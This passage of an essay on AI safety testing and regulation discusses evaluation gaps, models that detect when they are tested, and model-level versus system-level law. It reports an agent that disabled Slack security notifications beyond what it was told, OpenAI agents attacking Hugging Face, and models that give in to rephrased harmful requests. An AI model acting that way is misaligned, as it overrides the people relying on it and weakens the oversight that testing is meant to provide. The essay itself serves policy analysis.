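Experts can misjudge how long a margin will last. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so the surprise came largely from better models rather than a better harness. AISI says its results are a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

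### Tests before release and behaviour in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of two problems with tests. They may make a system look more useful than it turns out to be (the evaluation gap), and they may miss dangerous capabilities, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A safety margin protects only against missed capabilities.

A model can also behave differently in tests and in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reasoned a lot about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This was surprising because one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being checked. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

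Some failures depend on how a company connects a model to its other software. In one case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. A test of the model on its own would probably not reveal this problem, because the model would have no notifications to disable.

To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. When the new model calls a tool, another model simulates the result, using a copy of the files and records from the original session. The tested model may detect from inconsistencies in these results that the situation isn't real. The method also covers only the ways people already use AI. OpenAI says it is still working to cover more of the harnesses that people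 use.

Testing conversations rather than single prompts would help too. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper which argues that single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request but agree after the user rephrases it several times. Kumari adds that much of this testing still happens inside the companies that make the models.

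### Should the law regulate models or systems?

The best argument for regulating models is that it gives regulators one place to act. Few companies can train a leading model, but a competent programmer can write a harness in 100 lines of code. Someone who builds an agent to attack websites won't submit it for testing, so regulators may have their best chance to prevent the attack earlier, when the model's developer decides who gets access and with what safeguards. Unlike most of its customers, the developer also has a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and staff who know how to get the most from it.

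Supporters of regulating systems rather than models can reply that no developer can test a model in harnesses that don't exist yet. The same model may be harmless in a translation app and dangerous with a command line and a list of passwords. The company that connects these tools knows what they are and can restrict them. A Chinese court reasoned similarly when it held the developers of AlienChat responsible for its output.

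After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI cut off internet access for the systems that train its leading models. This restriction makes the systems less dangerous without changing what the models could do elsewhere. But a law requiring such restrictions would affect only people who obey it, and would do little about stolen models or models with public weights.

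Rules for models also need something to measure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has suggested basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is eᴸ, where L is the average training loss, so it can be predicted about as well as the loss. A regulator could measure it without choosing a harness, but it therefore doesn't reflect what a harness adds. For example, Astra's perplexity was the same when it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 as when it scored 98.6%.

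Which level to regulate probably depends on the harm. Rules for models seem better suited to deliberate misuse, because attackers won't follow rules for systems. For accidents in ordinary products, rules for systems seem better, because the company that builds the product chooses its tools and permissions. A developer could also state which harness, tools and token budget it tested with, so that a customer who goes well beyond them knows to test again. The EU AI Act already requires developers to give their customers information about the model, and that information could include these test conditions.

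Neither approach deals well with agents from different companies that meet on the open internet. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from those in which one organisation controls all the agents or several organisations agree on common rules. On the open internet, even if each company has tested its own model and system, interactions between the agents can still cause a failure that no single company can stop.
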